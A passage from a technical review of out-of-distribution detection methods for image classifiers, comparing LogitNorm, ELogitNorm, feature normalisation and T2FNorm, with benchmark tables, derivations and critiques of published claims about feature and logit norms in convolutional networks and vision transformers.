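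Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing all logits by one constant, which Wei and colleagues fitted on held-out images. Dividing by about 0.06 (0.04 times the average norm of 1.48) would restore the average length seen in training. After scaling, the LogitNorm network is slightly better calibrated than the ordinary one.

Ding and colleagues found the same problem in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with LogitNorm. Its ECE was 58.7% with raw logits and 4.1% when they normalised each image's logits as in training. An ordinary network reached 3.3% without any adjustment. Normalising each image separately also removes the norm's effect on MSP, even though LogitNorm had made the norm more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Dividing all logits by a single temperature keeps that effect because it preserves the ratios between norms.

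The claim that LogitNorm cures overconfidence needs qualifying, because much of its low confidence on unfamiliar images comes from low confidence on all images. Wei and colleagues observe that most OOD images receive a confidence of around 0.1, close to equal probabilities for all ten classes. With raw logits, an SVHN image of average norm cannot exceed 16%, whatever its direction. The temperature of 0.06 that restores sensible confidence for familiar images raises this limit to 99.9%, and the image's actual confidence then depends on how far its largest logit exceeds the others. LogitNorm does improve the separation between familiar and unfamiliar images, but calibrated probabilities for the familiar ones do not guarantee low probabilities for the unfamiliar ones.

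### Normalising the logits only at test time

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, took the idea of logit normalisation from Wei and colleagues but applied it to finished networks and to another task. They wanted to catch a classifier's own mistakes on images of known classes, so that a system could reject its least certain predictions. Their score subtracts the average logit m from every logit and divides the largest result by a p-norm:

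score = (M − m) / (Σ_k |z_k − m|^p)^(1/p)

Here M is the largest logit, and p = 2 gives the ordinary Euclidean norm. Unlike LogitNorm, which removes length from the training but keeps it in the score, this method removes length from the score of a network whose training rewarded it.

They tested 84 ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 images to choose p and the other 45,000 validation images to measure the result. Their measure is 0 if the score ranks all correct predictions above all errors and about 1 if the ranking is random, so lower is better. Two of the networks show how much the outcome varied:

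| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MaxLogit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Normalised MaxLogit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

Normalisation greatly improved the first network and slightly harmed the second. It or a related adjustment clearly improved on MSP in 58 of the 84 networks. Plain MaxLogit did much worse than MSP in both examples, although it often detects unfamiliar classes better. The common level of the logits may help to recognise unfamiliar objects without helping to decide which known class an image belongs to.

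The Euclidean norm (p = 2) works poorly in this score. Its average gain over MSP was 0.015, compared with 0.068 for p = 5. With many classes, the small logits can make up most of the Euclidean norm, so the score changes little when a rival class gets a high logit. Suppose there are a thousand classes, the largest logit is 10, and the other 999 are close to 1 or −1 in equal numbers, so that their average is near zero. The Euclidean norm is then 33. If a rival class's logit rises to 9, the score falls only from 0.302 to 0.291. With p = 5 it falls from 0.998 to 0.910, because high powers make the small logits negligible.

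Cattelan and Silva found that the networks that gained from normalisation were usually underconfident. Networks with very confident predictions already tended to rank their errors below their correct predictions. These results disproved their expectation that normalisation would work by correcting overconfidence. They had reasoned that if a network had learned excessively large logit norms for some kinds of image, it should make more errors on those images, and dividing by the norm would lower their confidence scores.

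Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, traced much of the effect to a common training technique. Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a softer one. With a smoothing strength α of 0.1 and ten classes, the targets are 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, this adds a downward push on the largest logit of

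α · (probability that the prediction is correct − 1/K)

With a thousand classes and α = 0.1, the downward push on the largest logit is 0.095 for a prediction that is 95% likely to be correct and 0.050 for one that is 50% likely. Training therefore suppresses the largest logit most when the network is probably right. In a ResNet-50 trained this way, errors had larger top logits than correct predictions with the same MSP. Dividing by the norm penalises those larger logits and restores much of the lost ranking. Xia and colleagues' formal argument considers adding the same amount to every logit. Centring the logits would cancel that shift, so in practice the effect must come from differences among the largest logits.

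The same ResNet-50 architecture trained with ordinary cross-entropy had similar top logits for correct and incorrect predictions at a given MSP, and normalisation hardly helped this model. After label smoothing, a large logit can thus be a sign that the prediction is wrong, even though detectors of unfamiliar classes treat it as a sign of familiarity.

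## Successors that normalise features or use distance to class boundaries

LogitNorm's large gains were with CIFAR networks and OOD images that looked little like the training classes. Later researchers tried it with larger datasets, OOD images more similar to those classes, and other scores, and found that it sometimes does worse than plain cross-entropy. Some successors normalise the feature vector instead of the logits, and others divide the logits by a distance to the class boundaries.

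### Where LogitNorm falls short

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K with LogitNorm for 30 epochs and used MSP as the score. Far-OOD AUROC rose from 85.23% with cross-entropy to 91.54%, but near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.02% to 74.62%. The near-OOD drop came from SSB-hard, where AUROC fell from 72.09% to 67.50%, while AUROC on NINCO rose slightly. Results were similar for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, which gained 3.8 points on far-OOD images and lost 1.8 on near-OOD images.

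Accuracy after 100 epochs was also lower than with cross-entropy, at 94.30% versus 95.06% on CIFAR-10 and 76.34% versus 77.25% on CIFAR-100. Doubling the training time narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10 but widened it to 1.4 points on CIFAR-100. Longer training doesn't seem to improve LogitNorm's detection. In *GEODE*, going from 100 to 400 epochs on CIFAR-100 raised the near-OOD AUROC of an ordinary network from 80.25% to 81.69%, while the LogitNorm network stayed at 78.6%. The paper calls this degradation, although the AUROC did not fall.

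The worst results came from combining LogitNorm with scores other than MSP. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, *GEODE* reports these near-OOD AUROCs:

| Training loss | MSP | Energy | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 83.34% | 82.50% | 81.87% |
| LogitNorm | 81.02% | 29.67% | 26.53% |

The short logits that LogitNorm produces probably explain the collapse. When all logits are close to zero, the energy score at T = 1 is approximately

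log K + (average logit) + ½ · (variance of the logits)

The variance can't exceed |z|²/K. With a logit norm of 1.5 (about what Wei and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10) and 200 classes, the last term is at most 0.006. A difference of 0.01 between two images' average logits therefore changes the energy score more than any difference in their spread could. ReAct has the same problem because it computes the energy score after capping the activations. An AUROC of 30% is well below chance, so the average logit may be higher for unfamiliar images. Lowering T, as Wei and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

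### Two kinds of collapse

Ding and colleagues trace LogitNorm's weaknesses to the features it produces. They computed the singular values of the training features' covariance matrix, which measure how much the features vary in each direction. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with LogitNorm, several of these values were close to zero. They call this dimensional collapse and argue that it discards information that other scores need.

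Ordinary training also concentrates features, since the class means of a fully collapsed ten-class network span only nine dimensions. The difference is therefore one of degree, and it may not harm detection much. In *GEODE*, KNN, which uses the whole feature vector, reached a near-OOD AUROC of 89.68% on a LogitNorm network for CIFAR-10, compared with 90.64% on an ordinary one.

The other kind is origin collapse. Ding and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with only two features so that they could plot them, and found that the features of SVHN images gathered near the origin. They also saw this with cross-entropy, and argue that LogitNorm encourages it by dividing by something close to the distance from the origin.

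This does not seem to be a fault. An unfamiliar image near the origin has a small feature norm and nearly equal logits, so both MSP and norm-based scores can reject it. The proposed cause is also doubtful. Biases aside, LogitNorm's loss does not depend on feature length, so it does not reward short feature vectors. Weight decay can shorten them, but neither weight decay nor the loss uses OOD images.

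### Is the logit norm proportional to the feature norm?

The argument about the origin depends on a proposition that the logit norm is nearly proportional to the feature norm. In the notation used here, with b for the vector of biases, it states that

s_min · r − |b| ≤ |z| ≤ s_max · r + |b|

where s_min and s_max are the smallest and largest singular values of the weight matrix. If the two singular values are similar and the biases small, |z| must be close to a constant times r.

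The upper bound always holds, but the lower bound fails when features have more dimensions than there are classes. Suppose a layer has three neurons and two classes with weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and no biases. Both singular values are 1, so the bounds imply that the logit norm equals r. But the feature vector (0, 0, 5) has a norm of 5 and two logits of zero. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with 512 features and ten classes, the null space has at least 502 dimensions. The proof wrongly applies s_min to every direction of the feature space, including the null space, although only K directions have a singular value.

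The proposition becomes correct if we replace r with |Ph|, the length of h's projection onto the span of the class weights, and define s_min as the smallest nonzero singular value. The second change is needed because fully collapsed weights sum to zero, which makes one of the K singular values zero and the original lower bound trivial.

Ding and colleagues report that |b| is only 0.05 to 0.35, or about 2% to 4% of s_max, as evidence that the bound is tight. This shows that the biases hardly matter, but not that |Ph| is a constant share of r. Their plot of logit norm against feature norm is more relevant, since it shows the two rising together. The figures below, from *GEODE* on CIFAR-10, help to judge how far this relationship holds. The last column is approximate because it combines the two averages before it.

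| Network | Images | Feature norm | Share of squared norm in the span | Length in the span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | ID | 6.25 | 72.2% | 5.3 |
| Cross-entropy | OOD | 5.93 | 65.3% | 4.8 |
| PFS | ID | 4.51 | 60.7% | 3.5 |
| PFS | OOD | 3.55 | 7.3% | 1.0 |

In the ordinary network, a feature's length in the span is about 85% of its norm for familiar images and 81% for unfamiliar ones, so the two are roughly proportional on average. This does not hold for PFS, a method that uses auxiliary images to push unfamiliar features out of the span. Its feature norms are only 27% larger for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, but the lengths in the span are more than three times as large. So the algebra does not guarantee proportionality, although training often produces it.

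### ELogitNorm: dividing by the distance to the boundaries

Ding and colleagues replace τ|z| with the average distance from the feature vector to the decision boundaries. The boundary between the predicted class j and another class i consists of the points where their logits are equal. It is a flat surface at right angles to w_j − w_i. Moving h straight towards it by a distance t reduces the lead of class j by t · |w_j − w_i|, so the distance to the boundary is the lead divided by |w_j − w_i|. Averaging over the other K − 1 classes gives

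D = (1 / (K − 1)) · Σ (M − z_i) / |w_j − w_i|

where M is again the largest logit. The loss, ELogitNorm, is cross-entropy computed on z/D, with no temperature to choose.

As an example, suppose a classifier has two features, which may be negative, and three classes without biases. The weight vectors are (4, 1) for A, (1, 5) for B and (0, −2) for C, so A's vector is at distance 5 from each of the others. For h = (3, 1), the logits are 13, 8 and −2. A's logit exceeds those of B and C by 5 and 15. Dividing these gaps by 5 gives the distances from h to A's boundaries with B and C, which are 1 and 3, and D = 2. Dividing the logits by D gives scaled logits of 6.5, 4 and −1.

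| Feature vector | Norm | Logits (A, B, C) | Distance to boundary with B | Distance to boundary with C | D | Probability of A after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3.16 | 13, 8, −2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.924 |
| (6, 2) | 6.32 | 26, 16, −4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.924 |
| (7, −1) | 7.07 | 27, 2, 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.987 |
| (4, 3) | 5.00 | 19, 19, −6 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.500 |

Doubling the vector doubles D but doesn't change the probability, so this loss, like LogitNorm, doesn't depend on the vector's length. The vector in the last row lies on the boundary between A and B, but D is still 2.5 because C is far away. D is zero only where all the classes tie. Ding and colleagues point out that in a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 these points form a 503-dimensional set, whereas only the origin has a feature norm of zero. They argue that the larger set keeps features from crowding into one place. But the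 loss doesn't reward a small D, so this argument is no stronger than the one about the origin.

D also stays closer to the feature norm than its definition suggests. For every vector assigned to class A in the example, D lies between 0.50 and 0.71 times r. If the class weights are fully collapsed and there are no biases,

D = √(K / (2(K − 1))) · r · cos θ

where θ is the angle to the predicted class's weight vector. ELogitNorm then divides the logits by a multiple of MaxLogit, and LogitNorm divides them by the length of the whole logit vector.

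The formula has no temperature, but the spacing of the weight vectors takes the place of 1/τ, so a network can sharpen its probabilities by spreading those vectors apart. If all the weight vectors lie a distance d apart, the scaled leads of the predicted class average d for every image. In the table, (3, 1) has scaled leads of 2.5 and 7.5, which average 5. For ten classes, a loss of 0.01 requires d to be at least 6.8. However, Ding and colleagues write that computing the weight distances needs no backpropagation. If training treats those distances as constants, the loss does not directly push the weight vectors apart.

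### How well ELogitNorm works

With MSP as the score, Ding and colleagues obtained these AUROCs, using a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-18 for the rest:

| ID dataset | OOD group | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.03% | 92.33% | 92.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.73% | 96.74% | 96.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.27% | 78.47% | 79.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.76% | 81.53% | 84.51% |
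| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.34% | 82.66% | 83.06% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.13% | 93.04% | 93.58% |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.02% | 74.62% | 76.88% |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 85.23% | 91.54% | 93.19% |

ELogitNorm beats LogitNorm in seven of the eight rows and recovers much of what LogitNorm loses on near-OOD images. It still trails cross-entropy on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and beats it on ImageNet-1K only because a gain on NINCO outweighs a loss on SSB-hard. The cross-entropy results for ImageNet-1K match those of the benchmark's published checkpoint, so the 30 epochs of fine-tuning may account for part of the improvement.

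ELogitNorm works with more scores than LogitNorm does. SCALE performs poorly on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but with ELogitNorm its AUROC rose from 82.62% to 92.36% on near-OOD images and from 86.46% to 96.94% on far-OOD ones. In the supplement's tables, however, near-OOD AUROC fell for all six scores on CIFAR-100 and for four of six on ImageNet-200, including a drop of 4 points for SCALE. These results contradict the supplement's statement that ELogitNorm improves every tested score on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

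A harder test counts altered images of known classes, such as corrupted photographs and drawings, as familiar. On ImageNet-200, all three losses then did little better than chance at separating familiar images from near-OOD images, which show similar but unknown objects. AUROC was 54.35% for cross-entropy, 51.92% for LogitNorm and 52.29% for ELogitNorm. On far-OOD images, ELogitNorm still scored higher than cross-entropy, with 73.62% against 66.11%.

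After 100 epochs, ELogitNorm's accuracy was 94.47% on CIFAR-10 and 76.67% on CIFAR-100, between the accuracies of LogitNorm and cross-entropy. After 200 epochs, ELogitNorm and cross-entropy were within 0.1 points of each other on both datasets, and ELogitNorm was more accurate on ImageNet-200 (87.12% compared with 86.58%).

Calibration depends on how the logits are scaled at test time. On CIFAR-10, ELogitNorm's ECE was 26.7% with raw logits and 1.8% after dividing them by D, while an ordinary network had 3.3% with raw logits. Ding and colleagues say their method is the best calibrated under every scaling, but this is true only when the logits are divided by D. Fitting a single temperature, as Wei and colleagues did for LogitNorm, is simpler and keeps the differences between images in the length of their logit vectors.

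*Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tries to improve LogitNorm by combining its loss with SPCP, a training method that shapes how the network's parameters contribute to its output. On ImageNet-200, this raised near-OOD AUROC from 82.66% to 83.20% and far-OOD AUROC from 93.04% to 94.11%, and restored accuracy to 86.37%, the same as with cross-entropy. In the same comparison, however, SCALE reached 84.84% near-OOD and 93.98% far-OOD on a network trained normally. ELogitNorm did better on far-OOD images, reaching 96.08% with KNN.

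### Normalising the feature vector during training

In *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) train the network with each feature vector divided by its length before it enters the last layer. At test time they omit this division and use the vector's length r as the detection score.

Their reasoning starts from neural collapse. Cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when the feature vectors of all training images are equally long, so an ordinary network learns to produce similar lengths, and they suspect that it does so for any input. If the network normalises its features, their original length cannot affect the loss, so training no longer pushes the lengths to be equal. The claim that normalisation frees the norm from neural collapse applies only to length, because the directions can still collapse. Ray credits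 earlier work by Haas and others with showing that normalisation makes collapse happen sooner.

The norms measured on CIFAR-10 fit this account. In ordinary networks, CIFAR-10 test images, SVHN images, scrambled images and pure noise all had similar average norms. With normalisation, the norms of CIFAR-10 images became much larger than the others and varied more. The table gives the AUROC of the feature norm without and with normalisation in training.

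| Network | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 82.4% → 95.8% | 84.4% → 88.4% | 86.4% → 89.9% | 92.4% → 92.0% |
| ResNet18 | 77.8% → 97.4% | 81.0% → 88.7% | 80.5% → 91.1% | 93.7% → 92.6% |
| ResNet50 | 85.8% → 98.6% | 77.7% → 90.4% | 77.8% → 91.9% | 93.8% → 94.1% |

The ordinary networks trained for 350 epochs and the normalised ones for only 60 or 100, so longer training does not explain the gains. The gains overstate the practical benefit, however, because an ordinary network can be scored by something other than its feature norm. Haas and colleagues also trained a ResNet18 with LogitNorm, which reached 97.1% on SVHN (far-OOD) and 91.0% on CIFAR-100 (near-OOD). Normalising features was slightly better on SVHN but 2.3 points worse on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, normalising features raised a ResNet50's AUROC on CIFAR-10 images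 only from 73.2% to 77.1%.

In these networks, the feature norm and logit norm were almost interchangeable for detection, even though the proposed bound does not hold. Averaged over 15 ResNet18s, the AUROC on SVHN was 97.4% for the feature norm, 97.2% for the logit norm and 96.9% for MaxLogit. On CIFAR-100, the three differed by only 0.2 points.

The wider spread of norms does not necessarily contradict Zhang and Xiang's finding that the norm works best when familiar images have nearly equal norms. A wide spread among familiar images does little harm if nearly all of their norms exceed those of unfamiliar images.

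### Why some vectors grow longer than others

Training steps increase the pre-normalisation length of feature vectors, just as they do under cosine losses. Draganov and colleagues show that the gradient is inversely proportional to this length. If the steps are otherwise alike and nothing shortens the vector, its length grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of steps, so taking sixteen times as many steps roughly doubles it.

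Haas and colleagues predicted that the longest feature vectors would be those that had changed most during training. They grouped training images by final norm and measured how far the features moved between epochs, and the groups with the largest norms moved most. Part of this is automatic, because turning a vector of length 40 by ten degrees moves its tip four times as far as turning a vector of length 10 by the same angle. Ordinary networks did not show the pattern, but their norms also covered a much narrower range. The result is consistent with the mechanism but is not strong evidence for it.

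If frequent updates lengthen vectors, rare classes should have shorter ones. Draganov and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four classes of very unequal sizes. A detector trained on unbalanced data might therefore reject familiar images because their class is rare.

The norm also predicts errors on familiar inputs. Haas and colleagues found that their normalised network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images rose almost steadily with the norm, except for nine images with very small norms that they could not explain. *von Mises-Fisher Loss* (2021) had reported a similar result for a cosine loss. Although that loss does not depend on the norm, the norm separated correct from incorrect predictions better than it did in a standard network.

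### T2FNorm: adding a temperature

Regmi, Panthi and colleagues independently arrived at nearly the same design in *T2FNorm*. They also divided the normalised vector by a temperature τ of 0.1, so the last layer receives vectors of length 10. With ten fully collapsed classes, the class weights would need a length of about 6.1 to bring the loss down to 0.01 if the vectors had length 1, but only about 0.61 if they had length 10. Detection and accuracy changed little for τ between 0.05 and 1 but deteriorated outside that range.

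T2FNorm keeps feature normalisation when it classifies an image and drops it only for detection, where the last layer receives h/τ. Any logit-based score can then use the feature norm. The table shows FPR95 averaged over a ResNet-18, a WRN-40-2 and a DenseNet, with nine OOD sets.

| ID dataset and score | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | T2FNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MSP | 51.9% | 22.9% | 21.0% |
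| CIFAR-10, energy | 34.5% | 55.3% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-100, MSP | 79.4% | 67.6% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 75.0% | 68.5% | 63.0% |

With MSP, T2FNorm is only about two points better than LogitNorm. It differs more in that it also works with the energy score, with which LogitNorm does worse than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-18's accuracy was 94.94% on CIFAR-10, slightly above cross-entropy, and 76.42% on CIFAR-100, slightly below it.

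The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained with cross-entropy had average feature norms of 6.16 for familiar images and 5.43 for unfamiliar ones, a ratio of 1.13. The ratio rose to 2.83 with LogitNorm and to 6.01 with T2FNorm, whose average norms were 0.90 for familiar images and 0.15 for unfamiliar ones. T2FNorm therefore places unfamiliar images closer to the origin, relative to familiar ones, than LogitNorm does, and it detects them better. This is further reason to doubt that origin collapse is what limits LogitNorm.

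Regmi and colleagues interpret the average norm of 0.90 as a sign that familiar images lie close to a sphere of radius 1 even before normalisation. But nothing in the loss favours that radius, and Haas and colleagues found norms above 40 with the same kind of normalisation. The average norm probably depends on the balance between weight decay and the steady lengthening of the vectors. Long vectors push MSP towards 1, so Haas and colleagues had to scale their features down before MSP became useful.

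In an ablation, Regmi and colleagues kept the normalisation on during detection, so that the score depended only on the direction of the features and not their length. The ResNet-18's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 19.7% to 48.66%, not far below the 53.4% of the cross-entropy baseline. Most of the benefit therefore came from feature length, even though length had no effect on the training loss.

### What each loss leaves free to vary

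All three approaches stop the network from lowering its loss by lengthening feature vectors. They differ in what else can affect the loss. The table assumes a correctly classified image and no biases, and uses ELogitNorm's formula as written.

| Change | LogitNorm | Feature normalisation | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen h without turning it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Lengthen all class weights equally | No effect | Lowers the loss | Lowers the loss |
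| Add activation outside the span of the weights | No effect | Raises the loss | No effect |
| Add the same amount to every logit | Usually raises the loss | No effect | No effect |

With biases, the first row remains exact only for feature normalisation, which removes the length before the last layer adds them.

The second row may explain why Regmi and colleagues found very small weights in LogitNorm networks. The average positive weight in the last layer was 0.032, compared with 0.107 for cross-entropy and 0.283 for T2FNorm. Weight decay can shrink LogitNorm's weights without raising the loss, and the logits shrink with them.

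The third row shows the clearest difference between normalising features and normalising logits. Feature normalisation discourages activation outside the span in training images, because that activation takes up part of the fixed length and leaves less for the logits. The other two losses do not depend on it. The feature norm should probably therefore track the logits more closely after feature normalisation, which is consistent with Haas and colleagues' nearly identical results for feature norm, logit norm and MaxLogit.

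Whether these differences matter for near-OOD detection remains unclear, because the main comparisons omit T2FNorm. *GEODE* leaves it out on the grounds that LogitNorm already represents the same approach. Ding and colleagues do not test it either, and write that it has not shown compatibility with other post-hoc methods. But Regmi and colleagues had already tested such combinations on CIFAR-10, where T2FNorm lowered FPR95 from 41.58% to 18.54% with ReAct and from 55.54% to 18.08% with ASH.

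## Comparisons across architectures: where the norm stops signalling familiarity

Most results so far come from convolutional networks examined one or two at a time. If the norm fails in such a network, the cause could be its architecture, its training or the choice of OOD images. Larger comparisons can separate these causes, especially if they include networks that share an architecture but differ in training. Five sets of experiments reach beyond a single convolutional design:

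| Researchers | Networks | Familiar data | OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | One ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 4 |
| Müller and Hein, in *Mahalanobis++* | 44 public models | ImageNet | 5 |
| Shijo and colleagues | 6 public models | ImageNet | 6 |
| Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier | VGG-13 and a vision transformer, each trained repeatedly | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a 20-class CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 6 |
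| Yang and colleagues | 5 networks | CIFAR-100 or ImageNet | 8 for each network |

Only the first of these has a detection result for the norm by itself. The others give indirect evidence, from scores that include the norm or methods that remove it.

### What LayerNorm does to the length

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors. An extra vector, the class token, usually gathers the information for classification. Just before the classifier, a standard ViT has no ReLU but a layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, which transforms a vector x with d entries in two steps:

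u_i = (x_i − m) / s

h_i = γ_i · u_i + β_i

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x. The gains γ_i and shifts β_i are learned and are the same for every image. The squares of the u_i sum to d, so u always has length √d. This is 27.7 for ViT-B/16, a common medium-sized model with 768 features. Doubling x also doubles m and s and leaves h unchanged, so any evidence in the overall scale of x is lost.

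The feature norm (the length of h) can still vary, but only with the direction of u, because the gains stretch some directions more than others. With four features, gains of 2, 2, 1 and 1 and no shifts, u = (1, 1, −1, −1) gives an h of length 3.16, while u = (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) gives one of length 4, even though both versions of u have length 2.

The logits show the same thing. Multiplying each class weight by the corresponding gain gives a new weight vector w′_k, and the shifts add a constant to each bias. Then

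z_k = √d · |w′_k| · cos θ′_k + b′_k

where θ′_k is the angle between u and w′_k. A classifier after LayerNorm therefore resembles a cosine classifier that has kept its weight lengths and biases. MaxLogit, energy and MSP all depend on direction alone, and splitting them into the norm and cosine of h is partly a choice of coordinates.

In some transformers, the feature norm can vary more. The Swin-B that Yang and colleagues tested applies LayerNorm at each position in the image, then averages over the positions. Without LayerNorm's gains and shifts, the average has norm √d if all positions have the same vector, but only √d/7 if 49 positions have vectors at right angles to one another. The norm therefore partly measures how similar the positions are, which may have little to do with whether the image is familiar.

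### The negative-aware norm on a vision transformer

Park and colleagues didn't apply their negative-aware norm (NAN) to the transformer's own features because LayerNorm could cancel the norm information. Instead, they froze a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, added a projection head with one hidden ReLU layer, and trained the head for ten epochs. They averaged the results over iNaturalist, SUN, Places365 and Textures.

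| Score | Source of the score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | Hidden layer of the head | 63.78% | 79.50% |
| NAN | Hidden layer of the head | 85.57% | 60.22% |
| Euclidean norm | Output of the head | 79.66% | 65.02% |
| MSP | Classifier on the head | 83.26% | 66.87% |
| Energy | Classifier on the head | 66.87% | 67.09% |
| Mahalanobis | Original ViT features | 78.42% | 71.86% |
| KNN | Original ViT features | 85.90% | 63.75% |

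NAN almost matched KNN in AUROC and had the lowest FPR95. Since the L1 norm was weak here, the count of active neurons probably accounted for most of NAN's performance, as it did in the ResNet-50 with a head. The Euclidean norm of the head's output did much better than the L1 norm of the hidden layer. The training loss normalised that output, so it did not constrain its length, as with the feature normalisation methods.

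The low energy result may come from the temperature rather than the transformer. The head divided its normalised output by 0.2, so if the class weights also had length 1, no logit could exceed 5. A perfectly aligned class would contribute e⁵ ≈ 148 to the energy sum, while 999 other classes with logits near zero would together contribute about 999, so the energy would mostly reflect classes the network considered unlikely.

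This test covers one transformer and four OOD sets. It shows that the negative-aware norm can work on a head added to a frozen ViT, but the 63.78% is for the new hidden layer, not the ViT's own feature norm.

### The same architecture with different norms

Müller and Hein did examine the features that ImageNet models pass to their classifiers. They wanted to know why the Mahalanobis distance works well with some models and badly with others. For class c, the squared distance is

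D_c = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average feature vector of the class and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. The inverse matrix gives less weight to directions in which training features vary widely. The detection score is the smallest D_c with its sign reversed.

The method treats each class as a normal distribution with the same spread. If that were accurate, nearly all images of a class in a high-dimensional feature space would have norms close to √(|μ_c|² + s), where s is the sum of the feature variances. In a SwinV2-B with 1,024 features, the norms varied far more than this, both within classes and between class averages.

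The amount of variation can differ between models with the same architecture. Müller and Hein found widely varying norms in several ViT-B/16 models, but not in one trained with "augreg", a tuned combination of augmentation and regularisation. They also measured the mismatch between each class's variance and the shared variance. The values below are squared relative differences, averaged over directions and classes, so 0.05 corresponds to a typical difference of about 22% and 0.14 to about 37%. The last two columns give the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance before and after scaling all feature vectors to length 1.

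| ViT-B/16 version | Accuracy | Variance mismatch | FPR95, original features | FPR95, normalised features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| augreg | 84.5% | 0.05 | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| augreg2 | 85.1% | 0.14 | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| MIIL | 84.3% | 0.12 | 47.1% | 30.4% |
| CLIP | 86.2% | 0.17 | 43.2% | 28.1% |

The models in the first two rows started from the same pretrained weights, but their final training on ImageNet used different learning rates and augmentations. The second model classified slightly better than the first, yet the distance score accepted more than twice as many OOD images with the second model. A change late in training was enough to make the norms vary widely.

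### How a distance score comes to accept short vectors

To isolate the effect of length, Müller and Hein multiplied the SwinV2-B features of NINCO images by a factor α, which kept their directions the same, and left the ImageNet features alone. The Mahalanobis detector accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images at α = 1, none at α = 2, and all of them at α of about 0.5. It still accepted all of them at α = 0, where every NINCO feature vector is zero.

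The formula explains how this can happen. As α approaches zero, D_c approaches μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c, whatever the image shows. In a high-dimensional space, most members of a class are far from its centre. The average squared distance of training images from their own class mean is exactly the number of dimensions, here 1,024, because the method estimates Σ from those same differences. If the squared distance from any class mean to the origin is less than 1,024, the zero vector looks more typical of that class than its average member does.

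The rescaling test used only one model and one OOD set, but the link between feature length and distance was more general. In the SwinV2-B, a ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) and a CLIP-trained ViT, the detector tended to rate images with shorter feature vectors as more familiar, whether they came from ImageNet or NINCO. The augreg ViT again did not follow this pattern.

### No signal and the wrong signal

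The norm can fail as a sign of familiarity in two ways. The first is that familiar and unfamiliar images have similar norms, so AUROC is near 50% and including the norm in a score mostly adds noise. The L1 norms in the projection heads of the ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 come close to this, with AUROCs of 57.99% and 63.78%.

In the second case, unfamiliar images have longer vectors. The norm is still informative, but a detector that treats longer vectors as more familiar ranks the images in the wrong order. Müller and Hein often saw longer vectors for NINCO images, both in models pretrained on additional data and in models without it. They report norm distributions for several models on one natural OOD set but no AUROC for the norm, so their evidence doesn't establish how often the reversal is strong enough to push a norm detector below chance.

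Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that the feature norm can stop signalling familiarity in a transformer. GradNorm, which multiplies the L1 feature norm by the unevenness of the class probabilities, averaged an AUROC of 81.7% over eight OOD sets with an ImageNet ResNet-50. The average fell to 51.8% with a ViT-B/16 and 39.3% with a Swin-B. MSP reached 85.0% on the Swin-B, so the class probabilities still separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, and the norm factor probably reversed the ranking. For the ViT-B/16, it is unclear from the combined score whether the norm was uninformative or reversed for some of the OOD sets.

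Reversing the sign of the norm would not reliably fix the problem. Müller and Hein also examined simple synthetic images, such as plain black or single-colour ones, which tended to have short feature vectors. A detector that rejected long vectors would catch many natural OOD images but accept the blank ones. Many of the natural images in NINCO also had fairly short vectors in the SwinV2-B.

The synthetic images' lack of variation produces weak activations throughout the network, which helps explain their small feature norms. Weak activations cannot be the whole explanation in a model that ends with LayerNorm, because LayerNorm removes the overall scale. In such a model, the images must also produce feature directions for which the learned gains and shifts give a small norm.

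### What normalisation gains

Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before estimating the class means and covariance, and to do the same with each test vector. Over 44 ImageNet models and five OOD sets, this lowered the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance from 42.5% to 34.9%. The averages for ViM, MaxLogit and energy were 41.9%, 49.0% and 53.0%. On NINCO alone, normalisation lowered the Mahalanobis FPR95 from 53.8% to 42.9%.

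It helped 41 of the 44 models. The exceptions were two augreg ViTs, whose norms already varied little, and a ResNet-50. The ResNet results look different when near-OOD and far-OOD images are separated:

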